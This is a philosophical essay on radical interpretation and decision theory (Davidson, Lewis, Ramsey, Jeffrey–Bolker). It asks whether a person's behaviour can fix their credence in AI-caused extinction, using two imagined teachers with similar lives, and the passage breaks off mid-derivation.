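# Radical interpretation and whether behavior fixes a person's credence in AI catastrophe

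## Credences, interpretation and the question about AI catastrophe

Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what a person believes, wants and means from facts that can be stated without mentioning any of these, such as how the person moves, what reaches their eyes and ears, and what they would do if circumstances changed. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis made it a central problem in the philosophy of mind in the 1970s. They wanted to know what makes it true that somebody has one belief and not another, rather than to find a practical technique for identifying beliefs. Interpretivism, an influential answer, holds that a person has just those beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of the person ascribes. This looks unproblematic for everyday beliefs about trains and weather, but it is less clear what it implies for a belief that affects almost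 nothing a person does. A belief about whether AI will wipe out humanity may be of that kind.

Suppose Anna and Ben live alike. Both are forty and teach at the same school. They pay the same share of their salaries into the same pension, and each has two children and a mortgage with eighteen years to run. Neither has changed anything in their life because of AI. Yet friends who know them well would say that Anna gives AI catastrophe a probability of about 1% this century, and that Ben gives it about 50%. (AI catastrophe here means that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future.) What could make these descriptions true?

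In public debate, people treat the odds someone gives for AI catastrophe as a fact about that person. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, and quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Readers argue about whether such a figure is too high, but hardly anyone asks what would make it someone's real opinion.

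### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, usually written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so Ben's 50% is a credence of 0.5. A utility, or desirability, is a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. Decision theorists combine the two in the expected utility of an act, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the person's credence in each.

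For example, suppose Anna can insure her $300,000 house against fire for $600 a year, and each dollar she loses lowers her utility by one unit. If she buys the policy, she loses 600 units whether or not the house burns down. If she doesn't, she loses 300,000 units if it burns down and nothing otherwise, so her expected loss is 300,000 × *p*, where *p* is her credence in a fire that year. Buying has the higher expected utility whenever *p* is above 600/300,000, or 0.2%. An observer who sees her buy the policy and assumes she maximizes expected utility can conclude that her credence in a fire is at least 0.2%.

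That conclusion depends on the assumption about money. If losing the house would be five times as bad for Anna as the dollar figure suggests, the threshold drops to 0.04%. We rationalize what she did by ascribing to her credences and utilities that give it the highest expected utility. More than one ascription does this, such as a credence of 0.3% with an ordinary attachment to money, or a credence of 0.05% with a dread of losing her home. The problem is general because, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) point out in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, all versions of expected utility theory tie a rational person's preferences to products of utility and probability, and different utilities and probabilities can give the same product.

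For fires, the observer can also check whether Anna tests the smoke alarm, whether she would still buy insurance at $1,000, and how much she pays to insure other things she loves. Each answer rules out some of the combinations. Fewer such checks are available for extinction, because no insurer would pay out afterwards and nobody would be left to collect.

### Three views of what a credence is

People who use credences freely disagree about what the numbers stand for, because they disagree about what sort of thing a credence is. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, mentions explicit judgements made on the spot, the intensity of a feeling of confidence, and implicit attitudes that may influence someone who is unaware of them.

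On one view, a credence is an inner state, presumably of the brain, and its causal role makes it the credence it is. Certain kinds of evidence typically produce the state, further evidence changes it into other such states, and together with desires it causes behavior. The number labels a place in this causal network, much as a number of degrees labels a temperature. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that this was Lewis's considered position, and that it makes a credence much more than a summary of one person's behavior. A state can have a role that it never gets to play, so a man may fear clowns because seeing one would make him run, even if he never sees one. The relevant role is also the one the state typically plays in human beings. Karl, the imaginary man whom Lewis set out to interpret, might believe he is a fool because he is in the state that plays this belief's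 role in other people, even if nothing in his own behavior is a reason to attribute the belief to him. Anna and Ben could therefore have different credences because they are in different inner states, however similar their lives have been.

Interpretivism defines belief by how a person would be interpreted rather than by an inner state. In Byrne's formulation in *Interpretivism*, a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute the belief to them. This interpreter is an idealized human observer who never loses concentration and makes no mistakes about the non-mental facts, but who starts with no knowledge of what the subject thinks. Byrne finds the view in Davidson and in Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, to really believe something is just to have that belief in the most predictive interpretation of one's behavior. The interpreter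 needs principles for ascribing attitudes, and Lewis's include making sense of the person's behavior as rational and a principle of charity, which is to ascribe attitudes that would be reasonable for someone with the person's evidence and life.

Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis was an interpretivist. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis 1974) reads very much like a statement of interpretivism about degrees of belief, and critics have often taken it that way. Byrne and Elliott both deny that he held the view, and in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". The argument about AI catastrophe requires only the position itself, regardless of whether Lewis held it.

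The remaining view is primitivism, the view that credence can't be defined in other terms. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson discuss a theory of this kind by the decision theorist James Joyce, who takes being more confident in one proposition than in another as basic, rather than deriving it from preferences. *Should you go with your best guess?* similarly treats degrees of belief as basic judgements of how plausible an outcome is, and explicitly distinguishes them from the numbers that would rationalize a person's preferences. If credences are like this, Ben can have a credence of 50% even if his behavior doesn't reflect it.

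### Unknown, underdetermined and indeterminate

Someone who says we can't tell whether Ben's credence in AI catastrophe is 1% or 50% may mean one of three things. They may mean only that we don't know, though asking Ben or reading his diary would settle it. They may mean that all the facts an interpreter may use, including those nobody will ever collect, fit both numbers, in which case Ben's credence is underdetermined. Or they may mean that there is no fact of the matter about which number is right, in which case his credence is indeterminate.

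Lewis supplied the further premise needed to infer indeterminacy from underdetermination. He presupposed that the physical facts determine a person's attitudes to the extent that anything does, so that where they leave those attitudes open, "there indeterminacy begins". On this view, two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed. Byrne concludes that if the physical facts about two physical duplicates leave a belief open, an interpreter may not ascribe it to one and withhold it from the other, but must treat both as having it indeterminately. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson instead assume that there is a fact about what a person believes, determinate or not. On their view, if someone's attitudes are determinate but the admissible facts do not pick them out, the theory of interpretation has failed and the belief is still determinate. The same finding about evidence therefore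 leads to contrary conclusions about Ben, depending on one's theory of belief.

According to interpretivism, if Anna and Ben were alike in everything an interpreter may use, any credence that fit one of them would fit the other. So 1% for Anna and 50% for Ben can both be correct only if the two differ in some admissible fact, perhaps in how each would react to news that neither has heard yet.

Indeterminacy is also distinct from imprecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains an imprecise credence as a state represented by a set of probability functions, like a committee whose members each have an opinion but speak for the person only as a group. An imprecise credence running from 1% to 50% is a definite state, which the whole set describes correctly. If a credence is instead indeterminate between 1% and 50%, there are several candidates and nothing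 makes any one of them right. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. The blog post *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy* grants that a range of probability measures probably fits people like us equally well. For words with unsettled meanings, it recommends treating the set of candidate meanings as the meaning, and it suggests that indeterminacy affects credence in a similar way.

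### The argument

For most people, whose work and plans have little to do with AI risk, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person's credences are whatever credences best rationalize the person's behavior.
2. Little of what most people do depends on their credence in human extinction.
3. So widely different credences in AI catastrophe, 1% and 50% among them, rationalize most people's behavior equally well.
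4. So there is no fact which of these credences most people have.

This argument applies a general theory of belief to one unusual belief, and similar arguments appear in both literatures. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention an objection by the philosopher Robert Williams, who argues that facts about choice cannot rule out "bubble interpretations", on which a person has a very low credence in events outside their immediate surroundings and does not care about them either. Extinction later in the century lies outside most people's bubble. A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The commenter doubts that the figures most machine-learning researchers give in surveys represent "their" probability of an AI catastrophe. The commenter presents this as a psychological claim, though,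 so it could be true on any theory of belief.

Anyone who identifies credences with inner states will object that the argument starts by considering only what people do. Elliott stresses that, on Lewis's fuller account, an interpretation has to fit what the person would do after sequences of evidence they never actually receive. Anna and Ben might both be paying into their pensions now, but Ben would cash his in if he heard of a serious accident at an AI laboratory, while Anna would not react. That would already be a difference between them. Interpretivists can accept this point by counting dispositions as part of behavior, but they then have to defend the claim that little depends on the credence for a much wider range of possible actions.

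Even actual behavior may provide more evidence of a person's credence than the argument allows. Despite its title, the post *You can't really bet on doom* describes some sensible choices for someone who expects catastrophe to come gradually. Such a person could bet against AI companies' shares or buy gold, and enjoy the gains for a few months before the collapse. Speech may provide evidence too, because Lewis favored a method that treats it as part of the behavior to be rationalized, without giving it special privilege. If Ben answers "fifty percent" when asked and Anna answers "one percent", their behavior differs, although an interpreter still has to decide whether Ben's answer comes from a high credence or from a wish to sound serious.

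The step from "little depends on it" to "equally well" is also loose, since a single donation or refused job could make one interpretation fit better than another. An interpreter can often accommodate a single act by adjusting the utilities, as with the fire insurance. A gift to an AI safety organization might come from a credence of 50% and a mild concern for future generations, or from 1% and an intense concern. The principle of charity limits these adjustments, because some concerns and opinions would be unreasonable in a person with Ben's life. Elliott says such principles mainly break ties between interpretations that otherwise fit equally well. It is doubtful how much they can help here, because informed people who share much of the same evidence have reached very different figures for AI catastrophe, so it is harder than usual to tell what would be reasonable for Ben to think.

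Suppose the tie holds. If 1% and 50% both satisfied every principle perfectly, Lewis would still have resisted the conclusion. He wrote that such a case would prove only "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He was less troubled by cases in which no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises do about equally well, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief. So it matters whether the rival interpretations of Ben are perfect or merely the best available. Davidson tolerated more indeterminacy. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson quote him as allowing that there may be no fact of the matter about what someone means, and as comparing the choice between interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. But 20 degrees Centigrade and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, whereas 1% and 50% look like different opinions about whether humanity will survive.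 A reader who is sure that Ben is the more worried person can take the argument as a reason to reject the claim that credences are whatever best rationalizes behavior, as primitivists recommend.

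## How Davidson and Lewis say beliefs are fixed

Davidson and Lewis both thought that someone who knew enough facts of other kinds could work out what a person believes. Davidson's interpreter starts from a speaker's preferences among sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand, while Lewis's starts from a complete physical description of the person. These starting facts limit what could give Ben, but not Anna, a 50% credence in AI catastrophe.

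### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson took the problem from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who had asked how a linguist could translate a completely unknown language. Quine's linguist observes which sentences speakers assent to, and when. But assent depends on both what a speaker takes a sentence to mean and what the speaker believes. If a woman assents on a dry day to a sentence the linguist has translated as "It is raining", the translation may be wrong, or she may wrongly believe that it is raining. Quine responded with a principle of charity, which for Quine limited how far the linguist may take the speakers' beliefs to differ from the linguist's own.

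Davidson came to think that an interpreter needs more evidence than a speaker's assent to sentences. According to Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson wanted to know what a speaker counts as evidence for what, which requires degrees of belief. Suppose one sentence seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof and another that it is raining. If these guesses are right, a speaker who becomes more confident of the patter should also become more confident of the rain. A record of yes-or-no assent would not show these changes in confidence.

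The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown how to derive degrees of belief from preferences among gambles. Davidson could not use this method because someone has to describe the gamble to the speaker ("you get A if C happens, and B if it doesn't"), and an interpreter who doesn't know the language can't tell what the speaker took the description to mean. So Davidson started instead from a speaker's preference for one sentence to be true rather than another. He thought an interpreter could detect this preference without knowing what either sentence means. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, describe the interpreter as observing choices between pairs of sentences. Rabinowicz notes that Davidson never explained how the interpreter would test every pair.

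The interpreter must first find the speaker's logical words. Davidson suggested looking for an expression that means "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke, because "not", "and" and "or" can all be defined from it. For example, "not both *p* and *p*" is equivalent to "not *p*".

The test relies on the fact that a tautology, a sentence bound to be true, has an expected utility between those of any sentence and its negation. Suppose a farmer's utility for rain tomorrow is 10, her utility for a dry day is −5, and her credence in rain is 0.8. The utility of "it will rain or it won't" is then the average of 10 and −5 weighted by her credences, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. So anyone who prefers a sentence to a tautology should like the tautology at least as well as the sentence's negation, and anyone who likes a sentence less than a tautology should like its negation at least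 as well as the tautology. If a person's preferences fit this pattern throughout when the interpreter reads an unknown expression as "not both", that reading is a good candidate.

This was Davidson's third attempt. In 1978 he had looked for "neither ... nor", relying on the principle that whoever prefers *p* to *q* also prefers not-*q* to not-*p*. This principle can fail when the truth of one sentence bears on the probability of the other. In 1979 he tried "one or the other but not both", assuming that such a sentence always lies between its two parts in desirability. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger showed him that it need not. Rabinowicz gives a counterexample with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 2 and 3. "The outcome is worth 0 or 2" has an expected utility of 1, and "the outcome is worth 0 or 3" has 1.5. Exactly one of these sentences is true when the outcome is worth 2 or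 3, and the expected utility is then 2.5, higher than that of either sentence.

An expression meaning "it is impossible that both" might pass even the final test. Rabinowicz thinks the interpreter can handle this by adopting a reading provisionally and dropping it if the later steps go badly. He is more troubled by the next step, in which the interpreter uses the Jeffrey–Bolker representation theorem (discussed in the next section) to derive credences and utilities for whole sentences. The theorem needs more propositions than any language has sentences, so Davidson would have had to show that it holds approximately for a real language. He never addressed this.

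The interpreter now has a number for each sentence and can see how the numbers change when clouds gather or a lion walks by. The last step is to apply charity by assigning meanings that make the speaker's beliefs mostly true and her values ones the interpreter shares, or can imagine sharing after living a life like hers.

The order of these steps matters in Ben's case. His sentence "AI will wipe out humanity" already has a number when the interpreter applies charity, so charity mainly affects what the sentence is taken to mean. If the number is 0.5 and Ben's life is placid, the interpreter might decide that by "wipe out humanity" he means something milder, such as the end of society as we know it. Ben's other sentences limit such reinterpretation. If news that makes him more confident of the sentence also makes him more confident of "there will be no people in 2100", the milder reading looks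 wrong.

But the number itself comes from his preferences, so if they leave it open, charity about meanings won't obviously settle it. The philosopher and decision theorist Isaac Levi suggested that Davidson's interpreter could also use charity to narrow the range of credences, by drawing on the interpreter's own beliefs and values. Rabinowicz answers that the interpreter can apply charity only when it is too late to help find the logical words. That objection doesn't rule out using charity at the end to choose among the remaining credences.

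### Lewis's Karl

Lewis let the interpreter know every physical fact about Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles. He called this interpreter a "mighty knower" and meant the figure only to dramatize the problem.

Lewis's 1974 paper lists six principles that a correct interpretation has to satisfy as well as possible. Four of them concern the language of Karl, the person being interpreted. The other two, rationalization and charity, are the main constraints on his beliefs.

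Rationalization connects attitudes with behavior, by which Lewis meant bodily movement. The interpreter's data include the path Karl's fingers take but not the fact that he is signing a check, since signing involves an intention that the interpreter has yet to discover. The interpreter divides what Karl could do at a given moment into mutually exclusive alternatives that cover every possibility. The beliefs and desires the interpreter ascribes to Karl should then give what he actually does at least as much expected utility as any other alternative.

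Rationalization alone excludes very little. Elliott discusses the "option-fatalist", a character Robert Williams invented. At every moment she is certain that she can do only one thing, and it is always the thing she does. Her behavior trivially maximizes expected utility because she never sees an alternative. An interpreter who relied only on rationalization could take anyone for an option-fatalist.

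The principle of charity rules her out, because nobody with an ordinary history of experience ought to believe such a thing. In the crudest form of the principle, the interpreter ascribes his own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever possible. Lewis preferred a version that allows for Karl's past. If everyone in Karl's village has told him that a harmless mushroom is poisonous, a charitable interpreter ascribes that false belief to him.

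Lewis made this more exact by supposing a single inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs. Given our evidence, the method should yield roughly our beliefs, and given Karl's evidence, it should yield roughly the beliefs ascribed to him. Likewise, a common set of basic values should yield both our desires and Karl's, once differences in belief are taken into account. Lewis required only an approximate fit because upbringing can change both the method, as when someone learns to distrust hasty generalizations, and the values, as when someone learns to like raw eel.

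Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that this is circular. To apply charity, the interpreter has to know what Karl's evidence is, and evidence has a content, for example that there is something round in front of him. An interpreter who knows only the physical facts doesn't yet know that content. Elliott replies that Lewis's theory doesn't require the interpreter to settle Karl's experiences first. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for an experience of something round, but it also has to produce the beliefs and behavior expected of someone who has seen a round thing. The interpreter solves for experiences, beliefs and desires together. This answers the charge of circularity, but it means that the interpreter can't examine any of Karl's credences in isolation.

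### Fit, and why Lewis needed more than fit

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis gave a more exact account, which Elliott reconstructs. It uses two functions over possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. *P* gives each world a probability and represents how Karl would form beliefs in response to evidence. *U* gives each world a utility and represents his basic values. When Karl's total evidence is *e*, his credences are the probabilities *P* assigns conditional on *e*. The expected utility of a piece of behavior *b* is then the sum, over all worlds *w*, of

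*P*(*w* given *e* and *b*) × *U*(*w*).

*P* and *U* rationalize *b* after *e* if no alternative to *b* has a higher expected utility. They fit Karl if, for every possible body of evidence, they rationalize what he would do after receiving it.

The words "every possible" make this much more demanding than the 1974 principle, which concerned only what Karl actually does. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers his utility by one unit and getting soaked lowers it by ten, so he should take the umbrella when his credence in rain is above 10%. On a cloudy day, he takes it. A constant 60% credence in rain would rationalize that. But suppose he would have left the umbrella at home under a clear sky. Then the constant credence doesn't fit, but a credence of 60% after clouds and 5% after a clear sky does. Lewis admitted that the picture was badly oversimplified. For instance, it leaves out intentions and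 assumes Karl's basic values never change.

Even so, Lewis expected fit to leave the contents of people's attitudes badly underdetermined. This is a particular problem for beliefs about extinction. In some possible worlds, AI wipes out humanity in 2095, after Ben has died of old age, and in others humanity survives. Everything Ben ever sees or does can be the same in both. Expected utility is an average over the two groups, weighted by Ben's credences, so an interpreter can change his credence in extinction and make up for it by changing the utilities. With a credence of 1% and utilities of −990 for extinction and 10 for survival, the average is 0.01 × (−990) + 0.99 × 10 = 0. With a credence of 50% and utilities of −10 and 10, it is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0.

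The definition of fit lets the interpreter make such a change for every combination of evidence and behavior, because *U* may give any world any utility. But the result is sometimes peculiar. Suppose news of an accident at an AI laboratory would raise the 1% credence to 5%. The average would fall to −40, which no weighted average of 10 and −10 can equal. On the 50% interpretation, Ben would then have to mind extinction far more in worlds where he has read about the accident. That interpretation would still fit, but hardly anyone has desires like that.

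Lewis added what he called principles of humanity to deal with interpretations like this one. Like charity, they favor attitudes that would be reasonable given the subject's life, and Elliott distinguishes three sorts. Some limit basic desires, since a basic desire for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Others limit what a person finds plausible before seeing evidence, so that we don't interpret Karl as expecting unexamined emeralds to differ in color from the ones he has seen. The rest limit the contents of attitudes. For example, they rule out wanting, for no further reason, to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

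A dread of extinction that depends on which newspaper one has read looks much like the Monday desire, so the principle of humanity gives an interpreter good reason to reject the peculiar version of the 50% interpretation. Other interpretations with a 50% credence may still be reasonable, since some sane people regard extinction after their own death as a catastrophe beyond comparison and others regard it with mild regret. We can judge how far the presumption of reasonableness narrows the range of interpretations later, once it is clearer how many of them fit a person's behavior.

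### What Lewis did not require

Elliott thinks critics have read a much stronger theory into Lewis's 1974 paper than Lewis held, and three of Elliott's corrections bear on the argument about AI catastrophe.

Lewis thought the best interpretation of Karl is the one that best matches the common-sense expectation that people are near enough rational, so an interpretation that makes Karl too rational is a bad one. Ideal rationality, he thought, would take enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so real people cut corners, and common sense already allows for this. His view helps anyone who thinks Ben's credence is 50%, because even if a perfectly rational person with that credence would perhaps have changed the pension plan long ago, Ben may never have got round to thinking it through. But tolerating some irrationality also makes the problem worse, because it gives the interpreter more credences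 to choose from.

Lewis did not rest his theory on a representation theorem either. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson read him as needing a guarantee that his principles have a unique solution, which the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem would provide. Lewis did say in a letter that he and Davidson both drew on the project of recovering probabilities and utilities from choices between gambles. But Elliott points out that such theorems assume more than decision theory does. Expected utility theory requires only that at least one pair of credences and utilities yield Karl's preferences. A theorem that delivers a single pair needs further assumptions, and Lewis had no reason to think that Karl satisfies them. If preferences alone had fixed Karl's beliefs, Lewis would hardly have needed principles about evidence and reasonableness. Elliott seems right, so doubts about the theorem count more heavily against Davidson,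 whose interpreter can't get credences without it.

The remaining correction, that Lewis was not an interpretivist in the usual sense, rests partly on his later writings. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he called the interpretivist's kind of analysis behaviorist and sided with those who reject it on the grounds that beliefs are inner states that cause behavior. He explained that his 1974 paper began as a conversation with Davidson, in which he had granted too much common ground. According to Elliott, Lewis's principles were a stylized way of stating the causal roles that people ordinarily assign to beliefs and desires. Elliott allows that Lewis counts as an interpretivist if the label covers any theory on which standards of rationality help to define belief, but he doesn't think a label that broad is very useful.

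Lewis used a pocket calculator to illustrate why a state's typical role in human beings counts for more than its role in Karl alone. In a mass-produced model, a particular hardware state counts as having a certain number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. Suppose a factory defect gives the state quite different effects in one machine. Lewis thought that machine still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state.

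By the same reasoning, Ben could have a 50% credence that has no effect in his own life, provided he is in a state that has the causes and effects of such a credence in most people. It isn't clear how much this helps, because Lewis preferred to assign content to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, and said that common sense gives little guidance about how the system divides into parts. Presumably nobody else is in exactly Ben's total state, so its typical effects would mostly have to be the effects it would have in Ben himself if his circumstances were different.

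### Four interpreters of one man

Charity seems to depend on who is being charitable. Suppose four people interpret Karl, and their own credences in AI catastrophe are 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%. Each ascribes to Karl whatever they think it reasonable to believe on his evidence. If his behavior doesn't settle his credence, each will ascribe their own to him, and Karl will seem to have four different credences. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised an objection of this kind in 2007. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson adopt it and add that, on a common-sense understanding, how charitable an interpretation is depends on who is judging it.

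The obvious reply is that the theory doesn't refer to any of these four people. Under the theory, Karl believes what the best interpretation ascribes to him, whether or not anybody ever produces that interpretation. In Lewis's 1983 wording, to believe that one is a fool is to be such that the best scheme for one's kind assigns one that belief. On this view, since the four interpreters reach different answers, at least three of them are mistaken.

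Lewis's more careful version of charity also removes one source of the disagreement. If the interpreters differ only because they have read different things, their differences should disappear once each asks what the common inductive method would yield from Karl's evidence instead of their own. Lewis anticipated the complaint that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion, and answered by asking whether we should rely instead on an opinion we don't hold.

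This deals with the dependence on the interpreter, but the reply still requires a best interpretation that the surveyors could get wrong. Suppose the four have read the same papers and still disagree. Then they differ in method, or in what they found plausible to begin with, and we would have to rank these differences by common sense. A craving for mud is certainly unreasonable by that standard, but it is much less obvious that the standard favors either 10% or 50% as the reasonable response to the literature on AI risk. If all four methods count as reasonable, four interpretations tie for best, and Karl's credence is indeterminate rather than relative to an interpreter.

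### Is the difference between 1% and 50% a change of scale?

Indeterminacy did not worry Davidson much. Like Quine, he denied that there is ever "one unique, correct way" of determining what people mean and believe, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* puts it. He compared choosing among the remaining interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that some critics have doubted that the choice is so superficial. Credences in AI catastrophe are a good test of whether it is.

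Utilities behave like temperatures. Lewis said that the zero and the unit of desire are arbitrary, so an interpreter who doubles all of Ben's utilities still describes the same desires. Credences are different because changing one can change which of two events Ben thinks more likely, whereas switching from Fahrenheit to Centigrade never changes which of two rooms is warmer. For example, the chance of two heads in two tosses of a fair coin is 25%. If Ben's credence in catastrophe is 1%, he thinks catastrophe less likely than two heads, and if it is 50%, he thinks it more likely.

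The interpreter could not turn 1% into 50% by converting all of Ben's credences, including those about coins, with a single formula, as one converts temperatures. On either scale, his credences in catastrophe and in its absence must add up to 100%, so if 1% became 50%, 99% would also become 50%. The new scale would then fail to distinguish what Ben almost rules out from what he is almost sure of.

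Davidson had one way to resist this. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, credences and utilities can change together without changing any preference, and how much each credence changes depends on how desirable the proposition is. Rabinowicz says Davidson was quite willing to accept this remaining freedom. Anyone who thinks preferences are the only evidence could insist that the two descriptions of Ben record the same facts, and that even the comparison with the coin is part of the notation. This is consistent, but the critics have the stronger argument, because a credence that doesn't settle whether Ben thinks catastrophe is likelier than two heads leaves out most of what people want to know when they ask for it.

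Lewis always treated such differences as real, not as differences of notation. If Ben has never thought the matter through and reacts one way on Monday and another on Thursday, every interpretation of him is an imperfect compromise, and Lewis could readily accept that his credence is indeterminate. But if Ben is clear-headed and 1% and 50% still both fit him perfectly, Lewis would have looked for another principle to choose between them.

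Lewis may have been more relaxed about unusual questions than this suggests. Elliott collects passages in which Lewis said that common-sense psychology leaves rare or strange cases largely unsettled, because it developed to explain and predict everyday behavior. Most of those cases are philosophers' puzzles, but people have had very little practice explaining one another's behavior by their credence in human extinction, so common-sense psychology could leave that credence unsettled too.

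Lewis wrote in 1983 that when several schemes of interpretation tie for best but assign Karl different attitudes, his attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the schemes differ. Lewis offered two ways of speaking about Karl's attitudes in such cases. The cautious way is to ascribe only what every tied scheme assigns. The other, which he called more daring, is to ascribe everything that any of them assigns. Ben has credences of both 1% and 50% on the daring way of speaking, and neither on the cautious one. He may still count as more worried than Anna on the cautious way, if every tied scheme gives him a higher credence than it gives her.

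## What a complete set of preferences would fix

Suppose an interpreter knew all of Ben's preferences, including those between options nobody will ever offer him. The method Frank Ramsey sketched in 1926 would let the interpreter work out Ben's exact credence in AI catastrophe. Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Davidson adopted, would usually narrow it only to a range, and for some people that range covers almost everything between 0 and 1.

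### Ramsey's method

Someone who turns down a gamble on rain may think rain unlikely or may not much want the prize. To separate these explanations, Ramsey started from a proposition the person doesn't care about, which he called ethically neutral. Bradley (2004) reconstructs the method in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* and gives the example of a dust storm on Mars, which makes no difference to any of his earthly concerns.

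Suppose Ben has dropped a coin behind the sofa. He prefers sun tomorrow to snow, and the interpreter asks him to compare two prospects. The first is sun if the coin lies heads up and snow otherwise. The second swaps sun and snow. If Ben's credence in heads were above one half, he would prefer the first, and if it were below one half, the second. So if he is indifferent, his credence in heads is exactly one half.

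The interpreter can then use the coin to construct a scale of desirability. Let a holiday in Italy have the value 1 and a holiday at home the value 0. If Ben is indifferent between a week at the lake and a coin toss that gives him Italy on heads and home on tails, the lake has the value 0.5. Whatever lies midway between the lake and Italy has the value 0.75, and the interpreter can keep dividing the scale as finely as necessary. The scale also extends beyond 0 and 1. If home lies midway between Italy and a week of dental work, the dental work has the value −1.

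Credences come last. Suppose Ben is indifferent between an outing worth 0.3 and the prospect of Italy if it rains on Saturday and home if it doesn't. His credence in rain must then be 0.3. In general, if Z is exactly as good as the prospect of X if P and Y if not, then

credence in P = (*d*(Z) − *d*(Y)) / (*d*(X) − *d*(Y)),

where *d* stands for desirability.

This formula works only if the prizes are worth the same whether or not P is true. Rain on Saturday hardly affects the value of a holiday in August, but extinction affects the value of almost everything. Ramsey therefore assumed that for any value, there is a possible world with that value in which P is true and another in which P is false. Bradley points out that this assumption contradicts the rest of Ramsey's framework. He replaces it with a principle he calls conditionalism, which says that for any P and Q, some further circumstance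 would make P exactly as good as Q, as a better hotel might make up for rain. In Ben's case, there would have to be a way for AI to cause human extinction that he would like as much as a holiday in Italy. Bradley thinks we can always imagine such circumstances, because how good or bad anything is depends on the conditions in which it comes about. Perhaps Ben can imagine an extinction in which everyone lives happily to a great age among machines and nobody wants children, but he probably doesn't have settled preferences about gambles with that as a prize.

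Neutral propositions are a smaller problem. No proposition is neutral in every respect, because how a coin lands matters to anyone who will get a prize for heads. Bradley replies that the method needs only propositions that make no difference to how much the person wants other propositions to be true. *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) later offered a theorem like Ramsey's that uses no neutral propositions. Ramsey left many details unfinished, and said that completing them would be "like working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

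Jeffrey objected to the gambles because offering someone a holiday in Italy if it rains makes the holiday depend on the rain, and so changes what causes what. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a prospect in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. A coin toss can't do this, so anyone who ranks the prospect has to imagine being offered something causally impossible. Ramsey's first step already requires this of Ben, since a coin behind a sofa can't affect whether it snows.

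### Jeffrey's theory

In Jeffrey's theory a person ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. A swim with friends may or may not bring on a cramp, so the desirability of the swim is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is if the person swims. If A and B can't both be true, then

*d*(A or B) = (*P*(A) × *d*(A) + *P*(B) × *d*(B)) / (*P*(A) + *P*(B)).

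The interpreter combines propositions only with "or", and each proposition keeps its own probability. He never attaches a prize to an event he chooses.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences have this form if they meet a few conditions. In Broome's statement, the preferences must rank all the propositions without gaps or jumps, and every proposition must divide into more specific ones. If A and B exclude each other, "A or B" must rank between them, which is called the averaging condition. The last condition, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability.

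Suppose Ben's school is choosing a new principal. He assigns a desirability of 0 to an outsider from Boston or Chicago, and 10 to a friend of his. His credences are 0.1 for the friend, 0.1 for Boston and 0.3 for Chicago. "The friend or Boston" then has a desirability of (0.1 × 10)/0.2 = 5, and "the friend or Chicago" has (0.1 × 10)/0.4 = 2.5. He would rather hear the first piece of news because he considers Chicago likelier than Boston, so the second gives his friend a smaller chance. If he had been indifferent between the two pieces of news, he would have considered Boston and Chicago equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whichever third candidate the interpreter uses.

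The test compares the probabilities only of equally desirable propositions. An interpreter can't use it to find out whether Ben thinks extinction is more likely than two heads in two tosses, because Ben dreads extinction and doesn't care about the coins.

### One set of preferences, many credences

Bolker also worked out exactly how much the preferences leave open. Give the tautology, which is bound to be true, a desirability of 0, and suppose that *P* and *d* represent Ben's preferences. Then so do

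*P*′(X) = *P*(X) × (1 + *c* × *d*(X)) and *d*′(X) = *d*(X) / (1 + *c* × *d*(X))

for any number *c* that keeps 1 + *c* × *d*(X) positive for every proposition X. Apart from the unit of desirability, nothing else is free. The new credences still add up to 1, because the average of *d* over all possibilities is 0. The ranking stays the same, because *d*′ is higher whenever *d* is higher.

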